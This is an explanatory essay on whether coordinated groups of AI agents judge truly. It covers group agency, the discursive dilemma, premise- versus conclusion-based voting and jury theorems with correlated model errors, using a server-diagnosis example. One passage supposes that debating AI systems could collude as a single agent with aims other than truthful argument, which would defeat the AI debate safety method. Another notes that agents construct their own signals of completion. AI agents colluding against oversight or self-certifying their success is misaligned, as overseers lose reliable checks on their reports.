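# Whether coordinated groups of AI agents reach judgements that track the truth

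## What it means for a group of AI agents to judge well

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on one task and deliver one result. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools. Besides answering questions, it can search files, run code or send messages, then use the results in its next step. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes teams of agents at work in drug research and in business.

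Agents in a group may vote on an answer, argue over it, divide the work or review one another's results. The result looks like a committee's finding, and readers must decide how far to rely on it. Philosophers ask the same question about human committees in social epistemology, the study of knowledge in social settings. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, distinguish two subjects in the field: how a person learns from other people, and what a group as a whole can know. Whether to trust a group of agents is a question about group knowledge, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from work on juries, courts and expert panels.

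### Four agents and a failed server

Suppose a shop's payment server stops answering at 02:10 one night, and four agents investigate. One reads the network logs, one the hardware sensors, one the software's error messages and one the record of recent changes. (Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, open with a similar team of three.) All four know that an engineer installed an update at 02:00. Each also has one fact that the others lack:

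- Network: requests to the server's storage began to time out at 01:50.
- Hardware: one disk has logged a slowly rising number of errors since 01:40, still within the maker's limit.
- Software: every error message concerns a failed attempt to write to disk.
- Changes: the same update has run on eleven other servers for a week without trouble.

No private fact is enough on its own, but together they point to the disk, which is what failed. The one fact that everybody has points to the update. Social psychologists call a task with this structure a hidden profile.

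The four agents count as a group under the definition in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which describes an agent system by its agents, their shared environment, their communication channels and the policy that organises their work. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also requires a shared goal. If the shop's owner had told one agent to find the cause and another to keep the repair bill down, the four would still meet the first definition but not the second.

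Coordination means that each agent adjusts its work to what the others do, for instance by not reading a log that another agent has already read. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts the ways of organising language agents into three types: centralised, decentralised and hybrid. In the server case, a lead agent might hand out the logs and write the verdict (centralised), the four agents might talk as equals (decentralised), or a lead might hand out the logs and leave the verdict to a discussion (hybrid).

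A group also needs a way to get from four answers to one. Aggregation combines the answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or an average. In deliberation, the members see one another's answers or reasons and may revise their own before the group decides. Many systems use both, with a discussion followed by a vote. The collective judgement is whatever answer, estimate or decision the procedure produces for the group, and it need not match any member's. If the four agents estimate the repair time and the system averages their figures, the result may be a number that none of them proposed.

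### Agreement, coherence, accuracy and truth-tracking

On the night of the disk failure, all four agents vote to blame the update. The vote is unanimous because the update is the only evidence all four share, so the tally counts one fact four times. Agreement can also come from the rules of the discussion. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes consensus among the conditions on which a system may stop. If a system stops only on consensus, every finished discussion ends in agreement, so the engineer learns very little from the fact that the agents agreed.

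Next the group writes in its report that the update leaked memory, that the leak filled the server's memory by 02:10, that a server with full memory stops answering, and that removing the update will therefore cure the fault. These judgements are coherent, meaning consistent with each other, but the first is false and the diagnosis is wrong. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List treats coherence as one of two challenges for a group; the other is correspondence with the facts. Coherence is worth having because an inconsistent report must contain at least one falsehood, but a consistent report may still contain many. List also shows that different voting procedures can turn the same individual opinions into different verdicts, each of them consistent, so consistency alone cannot identify the right one.

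Suppose that on another night the update really is at fault, and the group blames it. The group's answer is accurate, but suppose these agents blame the latest change whatever the logs contain. They would have given the same answer if the disk had failed, so their judgement lacks truth-tracking, which means giving the right answer because it is right, so that the answer would have been different if the facts had been different.

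List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* takes a precise version of this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick and applies it to groups. A group knows a proposition p if p is true, the group believes p, the group would believe p if p were true, and the group would not believe p if p were false. List measures the last two conditions with two probabilities. Positive reliability is the probability that the group judges p true when p is true, and negative reliability is the probability that it does not judge p true when p is false.

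A hypothetical example shows why a group needs both positive and negative reliability. Suppose updates cause 80 of every 100 server failures. A group that always blames the update is right 80 times, with a positive reliability of 1 and a negative reliability of 0. A group that uses the logs, with a reliability of 0.75 in both directions, is right 75 times (60 of the 80 update failures and 15 of the other 20). The first group is more accurate, but its verdict leaves the chance that the update caused the failure at 80%. When the second group blames the update, that chance rises to about 92% (60 cases in 65). When it clears the update, the chance of some other cause rises from 20% to about 43% (15 cases in 35). The update is still the more likely cause, but most engineers would now check the disk before doing anything drastic.

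Showing that a group's judgements track the truth therefore takes a series of cases rather than a single correct verdict, and the series must include some cases in which the usual answer is wrong.

### The inference from coordination to truth

People who trust a team of agents because it works well together rely on an argument they rarely state. They infer that the group acts as one because its agents coordinate, that it is rational because it acts as one, and that its judgements are probably true because it is rational.

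In practice, the argument often goes straight from the first claim to the last. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (2025) describes a set of agents with different personas that assess the same input separately, with the most common answer winning. It states that when the agents "independently reach the same conclusion", "it boosts confidence in the decision". It may well do so, but that depends on how independent the agents are. Prompting them separately keeps them from seeing one another's answers, but they may still make the same mistakes.

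To act as one, agents that coordinate also need a procedure by which the group can adopt a judgement as its own. List's counterexample is the crowd that happens to be in London's Leicester Square at a given moment, which has no such procedure. Four agents that avoid reading the same log are coordinating, but there is no group judgement to assess until something turns their findings into a verdict. On List's fuller account, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises it, an agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that current teams meet this standard, which is that agents may exchange messages and still have no shared model of their goals, resources or dependence on one another.

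Researchers can also look for unity in a group's behaviour. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) distinguishes aggregates of agents from integrated collectives by testing whether the members jointly carry information about the group's future that no member carries alone. He says he does not try to show that teams outperform a lone agent. A thoroughly integrated group may still give worse answers than one of its members would have given alone.

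How hard it is to show that a group acting as one is also rational depends on how "acting as one" is defined. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe agency to a group when a model of it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Because this definition includes rationality, it is harder to show that a group is an agent at all. The definition also doesn't specify the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything can count as an agent if it can be assigned any goal, including indifference between all outcomes. Even a more substantive goal may be the wrong one. For example, the four server agents might predictably behave like a single agent that aims to close the incident as fast as possible. List calls a group rational when its judgements are consistent with one another. Showing that a group is rational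 in this sense takes a further argument, because a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. This is a result from the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies how groups turn individual judgements into collective ones.

Both senses of rationality concern only the group itself, so a group can meet both and still be wrong about the server. For its judgements to be probably true, the members' answers must carry information about the cause, the relevant facts must reach the decision, and the procedure must reward finding the cause over finishing early. If the group relies on a vote, error correlation, the degree to which members are wrong on the same questions, must also be low. Coordination does not guarantee any of these conditions and can work against them, because agents that adjust to one another may come to share an error that only one of them started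 with.

### Better than what?

"The group did well" is an incomplete statement until one adds a comparison, and four comparisons are in use.

The easiest to pass is with the average member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, take from organisational psychology the term weak synergy for a team that does better than its members do on average. A team has strong synergy when it matches or beats its best member. Pappu and colleagues measure the shortfall as a relative gap:

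(best member's score − group's score) ÷ best member's score

A gap of zero means that the group matched its best member, and a positive gap means that it fell short. "Best member" can mean either the agent with the highest overall score or, on each question, whichever agent had the right answer. The second standard is much harder to meet, because a weak agent is sometimes right where a strong one is wrong.

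Both comparisons leave out the amount of computation used. Four agents that talk for several rounds use far more than one agent that answers once, so the fair comparison is with a single agent that has the same task, the same tools and as much computation as the whole group. It could read all four logs in turn, or work on the problem several times. It should also have good instructions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* mentions teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that better prompting of a single agent gave equivalent results.

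The last comparison is with a single agent that has all the information from the start, including the four private facts. Li and colleagues use this comparison to separate poor reasoning from poor communication. If one agent with all the facts identifies the disk, and four agents with the same facts spread among them do not, the problem was in their communication.

In an invented example, four agents, each with its own log, diagnose a hundred past server failures. No single cause predominates, so always blaming the update would be a bad strategy. Before any discussion, the agents get 40, 50, 50 and 60 of the failures right. As a group, they get 66 right. The other scores in the table are also invented.

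| Standard | Score out of 100 | Group's score of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 50 | Better |
| Best member overall | 60 | Better |
| One agent with the same budget | 70 | Worse |
| One agent with all the information | 85 | Worse |

A developer could truthfully advertise this group as having strong synergy, with a relative gap of minus 10%, while a customer could just as truthfully call it a waste of money. If at least one member had the right answer at the start in 80 of the failures, then in at least 14 of them the group had the right answer available but did not adopt it.

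The right standard depends on the question. A single agent with the same budget is the right comparison for deciding whether to build a team at all. An agent with all the information is better for diagnosing a team's problems, even where no real agent could have everything, for example because the logs are too long or belong to different companies. The average member is a weak standard, since hardly anyone would otherwise use a member drawn at random.

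Every score in the table also depends on somebody knowing what caused each failure. Without that knowledge, a group can still point to internal metrics, which are measures of success that it produces or controls, such as a unanimous vote, a closed incident, or a report that a fifth agent has reviewed and passed. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, notes that agents on open-ended tasks often have no ready measure of success and so construct their own signals of completion. An externally validated outcome is a result checked by something that the group neither produces nor controls, such as an event, a laboratory test or an independent expert. For the server, that could be a technician's bench test of the suspect disk. The server recovering after the agents remove the update is weaker evidence, because the restart alone might have revived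 it for a few hours.

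## Theory of group agency: does coordination imply rational judgement?

Philosophers who study group agency hold that some groups, such as companies, courts and states, are agents with judgements and goals that belong to the group as a whole. List (2021) supports this view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as goal-directed, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If they cannot explain this behaviour without assuming that the groups are goal-directed, List argues, they have provisional grounds for thinking the assumption is true.

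The argument covers only groups whose behaviour needs explaining in this way. Workers on strike coordinate closely, but List still counts the individual workers as the only agents, so coordination is not enough for group agency. Agreement isn't necessary either, because the members of a company may disagree deeply about its direction and the company may still act as a single agent.

### Made, not born

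Philip Pettit, the philosopher with whom List worked out much of this theory, holds that group agents are "made, not born". He rejects the idea, which he traces to Hegel, that a force over and above the members brings a group to life. Townsend, a critic of Pettit's theory, observes that this raises the question of who makes them. A team of AI agents is usually made by its developer, who writes the agents' instructions and decides how they reach a verdict.

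The developer has to supply feedback so that the group learns what it has already judged and corrects itself when a new judgement does not fit. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example that shows why. A political party decides everything by majority vote. It votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut its other spending, which its earlier votes already require unless it is willing to borrow. But a different set of members may form the majority each time, so voting alone does not keep the party consistent. Somebody has to compare the new vote with the old ones and, if they conflict, make the party choose which to give up. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with purposes will meet this problem and has to solve it by imposing "the discipline of reason" at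 the level of the group rather than of the individual.

A team of agents that keeps no record of its verdicts lacks this feedback, however smoothly its members share the work.

### Three agents and two premises

The party's trouble is an example of what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents must decide whether to undo an update on the shop's server. The shop's rule is to undo it if and only if the faults began after the installation (P) and the update changed the code that writes to disk (Q).

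| | P | Q | P and Q: undo the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because different majorities accept the two premises. A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and only A accepts both.

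Scholars of law and economics first noticed the pattern in courts, where two judges out of three may find that there was a valid contract, and two that the defendant's conduct was a breach, although only one finds the defendant liable. In another, more extreme example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition has majority support, but all three workers oppose the purchase. If the group reasons from its majority views on the conditions, it will buy a device that none of its members wants to buy.

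### The impossibility result

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit consider all rules that turn the members' judgements into a set of judgements for the group, where the questions include at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. They set three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
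- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgements is rational, in the sense used here, if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if it includes each proposition at issue or its negation, consistent if it never includes both, and deductively closed if it includes every proposition at issue that follows from others in the set. List and Pettit prove that no rule meeting the three conditions on aggregation always gives the group a rational set of judgements.

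The three server agents illustrate the proof. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters. The negation's supporters are B and C, who both reject the conjunction. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. It must then also accept P, which follows from "P and Q", but P is one of the propositions it did not accept. List and Pettit's general proof covers any group of two or more.

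A group therefore has to give something up to be sure of staying rational. A team whose lead agent writes the verdict gives up anonymity, and its judgements are consistent if the lead's are. A team that talks until its members' views line up gives up universal domain. Views line up in this sense if the agents can be ordered in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of agents is odd, majority voting then returns exactly the middle agent's judgements, so the group is consistent but is right only where that agent is right.

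A group can also give up completeness and accept only propositions with very strong support. If there are *k* propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one), a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees that the group will not contradict itself. With P, Q and their conjunction, the threshold is more than two thirds, so a group of three would have to be unanimous. The group in the table would reach no verdict on any of the three propositions. Finally, a group can give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion.

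The dilemma arises only when a group judges several connected propositions, so it can affect a group that writes a diagnosis and gives its reasons, but not one that answers a single yes-or-no question by majority vote. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, work out which sets of propositions allow a rule that treats members equally and still gives rational results.

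### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

These remedies are meant only to secure consistency, so their accuracy has to be calculated separately. The natural comparison is between premise-based voting, in which the group votes on P and on Q and deduces the rest, and conclusion-based voting, in which each agent reasons for itself and the group votes only on the result. According to *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), a commentary on List and Pettit's later book *Group Agency*, the book favours the premise-based method with some qualifications.

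Suppose that each of three agents is right about each premise 70% of the time, and that all their errors are independent. If both premises are true, the probability that a majority accepts P is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and the probability that the group accepts both premises is 0.784², or about 61%. In conclusion-based voting, an agent accepts the conjunction only if it accepts both premises, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that a majority does so is

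0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49

so the vote does no better than one agent alone. More agents would make it worse, because each is slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the conclusion, and a majority vote magnifies that tendency (the jury theorem working in reverse). With 101 agents, conclusion-based voting would be right about 42% of the time, while premise-based voting would almost never fail.

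That comparison makes the premise-based method look better than it is, because it covers only the case where the right answer is yes. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict in the other cases as well, again with three agents.

| The facts | One agent alone | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 79% | 83% | 89% |
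| Both false | 91% | 95% | 98% |

An agent that doubts either premise votes against the conclusion, so conclusion-based voting leans towards no, which helps when no is correct. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both methods are right in about 81% of cases. The premise-based vote is right in 61% of cases where the conclusion is true and 87% of cases where it is false, against 49% and 92% for the conclusion-based vote. List calls these two rates positive and negative reliability. The shop should choose according to which mistake is worse. If undoing a sound update takes five minutes and leaving a bad one in place loses a day's sales, it should have its agents vote on the premises.

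A correct verdict can also rest on incorrect reasons. The premise-based group judges both premises correctly 61% of the time, regardless of which premises are true. When exactly one premise is false, it reaches the correct verdict 83% of the time, so in about a quarter of those cases it is mistaken about at least one premise. This doesn't matter to an engineer who needs only the verdict, but an engineer who repairs whatever the group named as the fault may repair the wrong thing.

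### Inferring agency from behaviour

Some teams of agents never vote, and an observer can see only what they do. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for such cases. It uses two causal models of the same group, a detailed one that contains every member and a simple one that treats the group as a single decision-maker with a goal. The investigator changes something in the detailed model, such as what the members want, and makes the corresponding change in the simple one. If the two models still predict the same outcome, and the single decision-maker responds rationally, the group counts as a collective agent.

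Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether a group's behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a single agent, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country set its pollution level by some voting method. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax might, and predicted each country's new level with a single-agent model. They compared these predictions with a forecast of no change. When the median vote decided, the model had 88.6% less error than the no-change forecast. Under a method that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, it had 95.0% less. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the no-change forecast. The citizens were the same throughout, so how far a country behaved like an agent depended on its voting method, which fits Pettit's claim that group agents are made. However,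 Jørgensen and colleagues also worry that AI agents might form a collective agent without anyone intending it.

In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share the payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 0, they are perfectly coordinated and have the same goal, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. But a single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two rational agents can therefore coordinate on an outcome that no rational agent would choose for the pair. They would count as a collective agent if each instead chose as though it moved first and the other would follow.

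Behaviour is a poorer guide to what a group believes. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse actor-critic learning systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one. Neither aims for the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. The proof of this assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right. With an inaccurate critic, the actor would still choose actions with high predictions, even if they brought little reward. The pair's success therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which cooperation between the two does not guarantee.

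The test supports a limited conclusion about belief. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it would act differently in at least two settings. They prove that, under a technical condition, members whose policies never respond to anything cannot form a non-trivial agent. The group that always blames the update is trivial in this sense. If a group's actions change in suitable ways when the facts change, those actions carry information about the facts, which is a good part of what truth-tracking requires.

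But these facts are the ones that matter for the group's goal, and behaviour does not generally reveal that goal. If the server team undoes an update whenever one appears in the logs, it may believe that the update caused the incident, or it may have no view about the cause and only want to close the incident. A shared goal could even do harm in AI debate, a safety method in which systems argue against each other. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the method depends on the debaters being opponents, and that its guarantees could fail if they came to act as one agent with some aim other than truthful argument.

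List's account is more cautious than the behavioural test in treating successful prediction only as evidence that something is an agent. To be one, it must actually have the beliefs, goals and capacity to act that his definition requires. Any physical system that supports these can be an agent, so List describes a company or a court as an AI system whose hardware is social instead of electronic. A team of language agents has both kinds of hardware, since its members run on computers and its votes and division of labour are social arrangements. List also notes that group agents and AI systems both combine inputs from several sources, must be rational as a whole to function well, and must revise their beliefs in response to their environment. Only the last requirement connects the group's beliefs to the facts, and a group that meets it can still hold false beliefs.

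### The argument from success

The best support for inferring truth from coordination comes from a group's contact with its environment. Suppose a group has pursued a goal for a long time in varied conditions, in an environment where actions based on false beliefs usually fail and failure has serious consequences. If the group has kept succeeding, the most likely explanation is that most of the beliefs behind its actions are true.

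A team's repair record can be strong evidence that it has some knowledge of what is wrong with the server. Suppose the server fails 20 times, a bad update and a bad disk are equally likely each time, and the team may attempt one repair per failure. A team that guessed would fix about 10. Its chance of fixing 18 or more would be about 1 in 5,000, so a team that does fix 18 is almost certainly not just guessing.

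One reply is that a group can be coherent, as the theory of group agency requires, without being accurate. The premise-based group never contradicts itself, but when both premises are true it is still wrong 39% of the time. A defender can fairly answer that the evidence of truth is meant to come from the group's successes, not its coherence. However, success supports only the beliefs it depends on. Suppose the team believes that updates leak memory, so it responds to every failure by undoing the latest update and restarting the server. Restarting fixes many faults whatever their cause, so a hundred fixes would be excellent evidence that the procedure works but hardly any evidence about memory leaks. The team would discover its mistake only when somebody acted on that belief separately, for example by buying more memory.

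A group's habits may also succeed because they suit its surroundings. *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* contrasts the designed consistency that List and Pettit recommend with the tradition of ecological rationality associated with Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer. In this tradition, a simple rule is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. Such a rule can work for years without the group knowing why, and can fail when the environment changes. The argument from success therefore applies best to conditions like those in which the group succeeded.

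An outside checker does more damage to the argument. Imagine a team of agents writing a program, with a compiler (which translates code into a form that the machine can run) and a set of tests to check each attempt. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and that the checks never make a mistake. After 60 attempts, the chance that the team has produced a correct program is

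1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Nineteen out of 20 of the team's attempts were wrong, but somebody who saw only the finished programs would think that the team had excellent judgement. The team searched, and its results tracked the truth because of the checks. Similarly, a team that guesses between two possible causes will fix all 20 server failures if it may try a second repair when the first one fails.

The argument's defenders can reply that even a 5% success rate takes a good deal of knowledge, because random typing would not produce a working program in 60 attempts or in 60 million. They can also count the checker as part of the system, in which case the system does track the truth. Both replies are correct, but the second supports trusting the system only on matters that its checker covers. A compiler will reject a program with a misspelt command and pass one that charges every customer the wrong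 price. A record of success with a checker is therefore weak evidence about how the same team will judge questions that no checker covers. Better evidence would come from recording which attempts the team believes are correct before the checks run, and then scoring those beliefs.

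## Theory and measurement of majority voting: when agents share mistakes

A group that votes on a single yes-or-no question avoids the discursive dilemma, but its answer may still be false. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each member is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong and the members make their mistakes independently. Language models often make the same mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how well Condorcet's result holds for them.

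### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns majority votes between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it makes two simple assumptions about the voters, competence and independence. In the usual version, competence means that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right does not help predict whether another is. The theorem also assumes that one option is objectively correct, so it does not apply to votes on matters of taste. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct option the main metaphysical assumption in their 2019 handbook chapter, also titled *Jury Theorems*.

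Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time, as in the calculation for the three server agents. With nine voters, at least five must be right, which has a probability of

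Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of nine. With 25 voters the figure is 98%. If voters are right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, as it did in the conclusion-based vote.

These figures assume that all the votes are counted together. Teams of agents often have layers, and *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a flat vote of nine workers with a hierarchy in which three leads each collect three votes. If each worker is right 70% of the time and the leads pass up only their majority verdicts, the team is right 88% of the time instead of 90%, because the verdicts don't show whether a vote was 3–0 or 2–1. If the leads pass up the counts, the hierarchy is as accurate as the flat vote.

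### The effective number of votes

Suppose the shop's server agents all learned about disks from the same faulty manual. Each may be right 70% of the time overall, but they will tend to be wrong on the same questions about disks, so a fourth wrong vote adds no evidence to the first three.

To put a number on this, let X be 1 when a voter is right and 0 when the voter is wrong. The variance of X is *p*(1 − *p*). If the error correlation between any two voters is ρ, their covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The share of voters who are right is the average of *N* such variables, so its variance is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

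[*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) × ρ*p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) ÷ *N*

With independent voters, ρ is zero and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the actual group's:

*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For nine voters with an error correlation of 0.44, *N*ₑ is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about 2. Adding more voters hardly helps, because *N*ₑ can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 2.3 here. A hundred voters with the same correlation would count as 2.2 independent voters.

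The effective number describes how much the vote share varies from question to question, and it doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. If nine 70% voters all give the same answer as one member on 44% of questions and vote independently on the rest, their correlation is 0.44 and their effective number is about two, but their majority is right about 81% of the time. Two independent voters who settle ties with a coin would be right only 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone. The formula is useful for showing that a panel contains less information than its size suggests, but it predicts the panel's accuracy poorly.

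### Many samples from one model

The easiest way to assemble a panel is to ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The answers can differ because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) works out what happens as the number of samples grows.

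A model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question. With more samples, each answer's share of the vote approaches that probability, so the model's most probable answer becomes almost certain to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. The right answer might win a vote of five samples by luck, but it will almost certainly lose a vote of a thousand.

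As more samples from a model vote, the vote's accuracy approaches the proportion of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. This can be lower than the accuracy of a single sample. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 40% of the time on the other 40. A single sample gets 70 questions right on average (54 + 16), but a vote among thousands of samples gets only 60, because it gets all 40 harder questions wrong. If the model were instead right 70% of the time on every question, the same vote would get all 100 right.

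The example also illustrates what Dietrich and Spiekermann call a fundamental tension between competence and independence. The samples are independent on any one question, but on 40 of the questions they are not competent. Averaging over all 100 questions makes them competent but no longer independent, because a wrong answer suggests that the question is one of the 40, where other samples are more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, but as the example shows, this claim also needs a premise about how often voters face questions they tend to get wrong.

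Fortuna and Bertalanič also calculate the most that voting can gain or lose. For yes-or-no questions, if a single sample is right with average probability *p*, the accuracy of a very large vote differs from *p* by at most

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)

where ρ now measures how much the difficulty of the questions varies for this model. With *p* at 70% and ρ at 0.9, voting can add about four percentage points at best.

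Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the prediction on 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 3 to 20 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five samples scored 34.1%, although at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. Across the question-answering tasks, the theory predicted the accuracy of votes to within half a point on average. Most of the models had to state their answer before explaining it, which kept the scores low. If models reason first, the differences between their samples may be more useful for voting.

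Some larger models' answers barely vary between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which language models stand in for individual voters, reports that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, compared with 84–90% for Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served groups of voters. Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit, because it removes the random scatter in a model's answers but not a bias that all of its samples share.

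### What a unanimous vote is worth

When voters are independent and each is right with probability *p*, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the factor is 7/3. If both answers were equally likely at the start, a nine-to-zero vote gives odds of (7/3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. Only the margin matters, so a five-to-four vote gives odds of 7 to 3, the same as a single vote.

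Now suppose that all nine voters give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, and that on the rest they are independent and each right 70% of the time. Out of 10,000 questions, 1,000 produce a unanimous wrong verdict. On the other 9,000, all nine voters are right about 363 times and almost never all wrong. About 73% of unanimous verdicts (1,000 out of 1,363) are therefore wrong. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* uses a model with the same structure, in which a shared failure occurs with some probability and changes every worker's error rate at once.

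Part of the change comes from lower competence, since these voters are right only 63% of the time overall. But even if they did well enough on the ordinary questions to keep their overall accuracy at 70%, a unanimous verdict would still be wrong about half the time.

The majority verdict in this example is right on 81% of all questions, far more often than a single voter. When the vote is divided, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The engineer's only mistake is to treat unanimity as the strongest sign that the verdict is right. An engineer who knew the pattern could follow divided votes, reverse unanimous ones, and be right on 87% of questions.

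The error correlation in the example is 0.19, which makes nine voters equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. Shared errors that fall on the same few questions can therefore be a serious problem even when the average correlation is modest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds that, in real models, errors shared by most of a panel affect consensus differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and that the two kinds call for different voting methods.

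### Two additions to the theorem

Standard formulas for correlated votes use one correlation for all cases. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, let it differ between good and bad cases. Their committee approves or rejects proposals, and each member's vote depends on a hidden score with a shared part and a private part. The latent correlation ρ is the proportion of the score's variance that comes from the shared part. More members average out the private parts, but the shared part remains, so the error of an ever larger majority falls only to

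Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 70% of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 25%. An infinite committee would remove only a sixth of one member's errors. (Latent correlations are higher than correlations between the errors themselves. Here, 0.6 corresponds to about 0.39.)

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote when errors correlate more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones. In code review, for instance, every reviewer may approve a program with a subtle bug, while one reviewer may mistakenly object to a sound program.

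To measure these effects, the researchers collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from plausible misconceptions. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages are too close for unanimity to be a general warning sign, although the gap was wider for individual pairs. Repeated samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00.

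Li and Hai then used half of the cases to choose how many approvals a committee should require, and the other half to measure the loss from its mistakes. A simple majority had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number according to the harm from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, while assuming independent errors, cut the loss to 52.50. Taking the measured correlations into account cut it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from considering the harm from each kind of error, which a developer can estimate without measuring any correlation.

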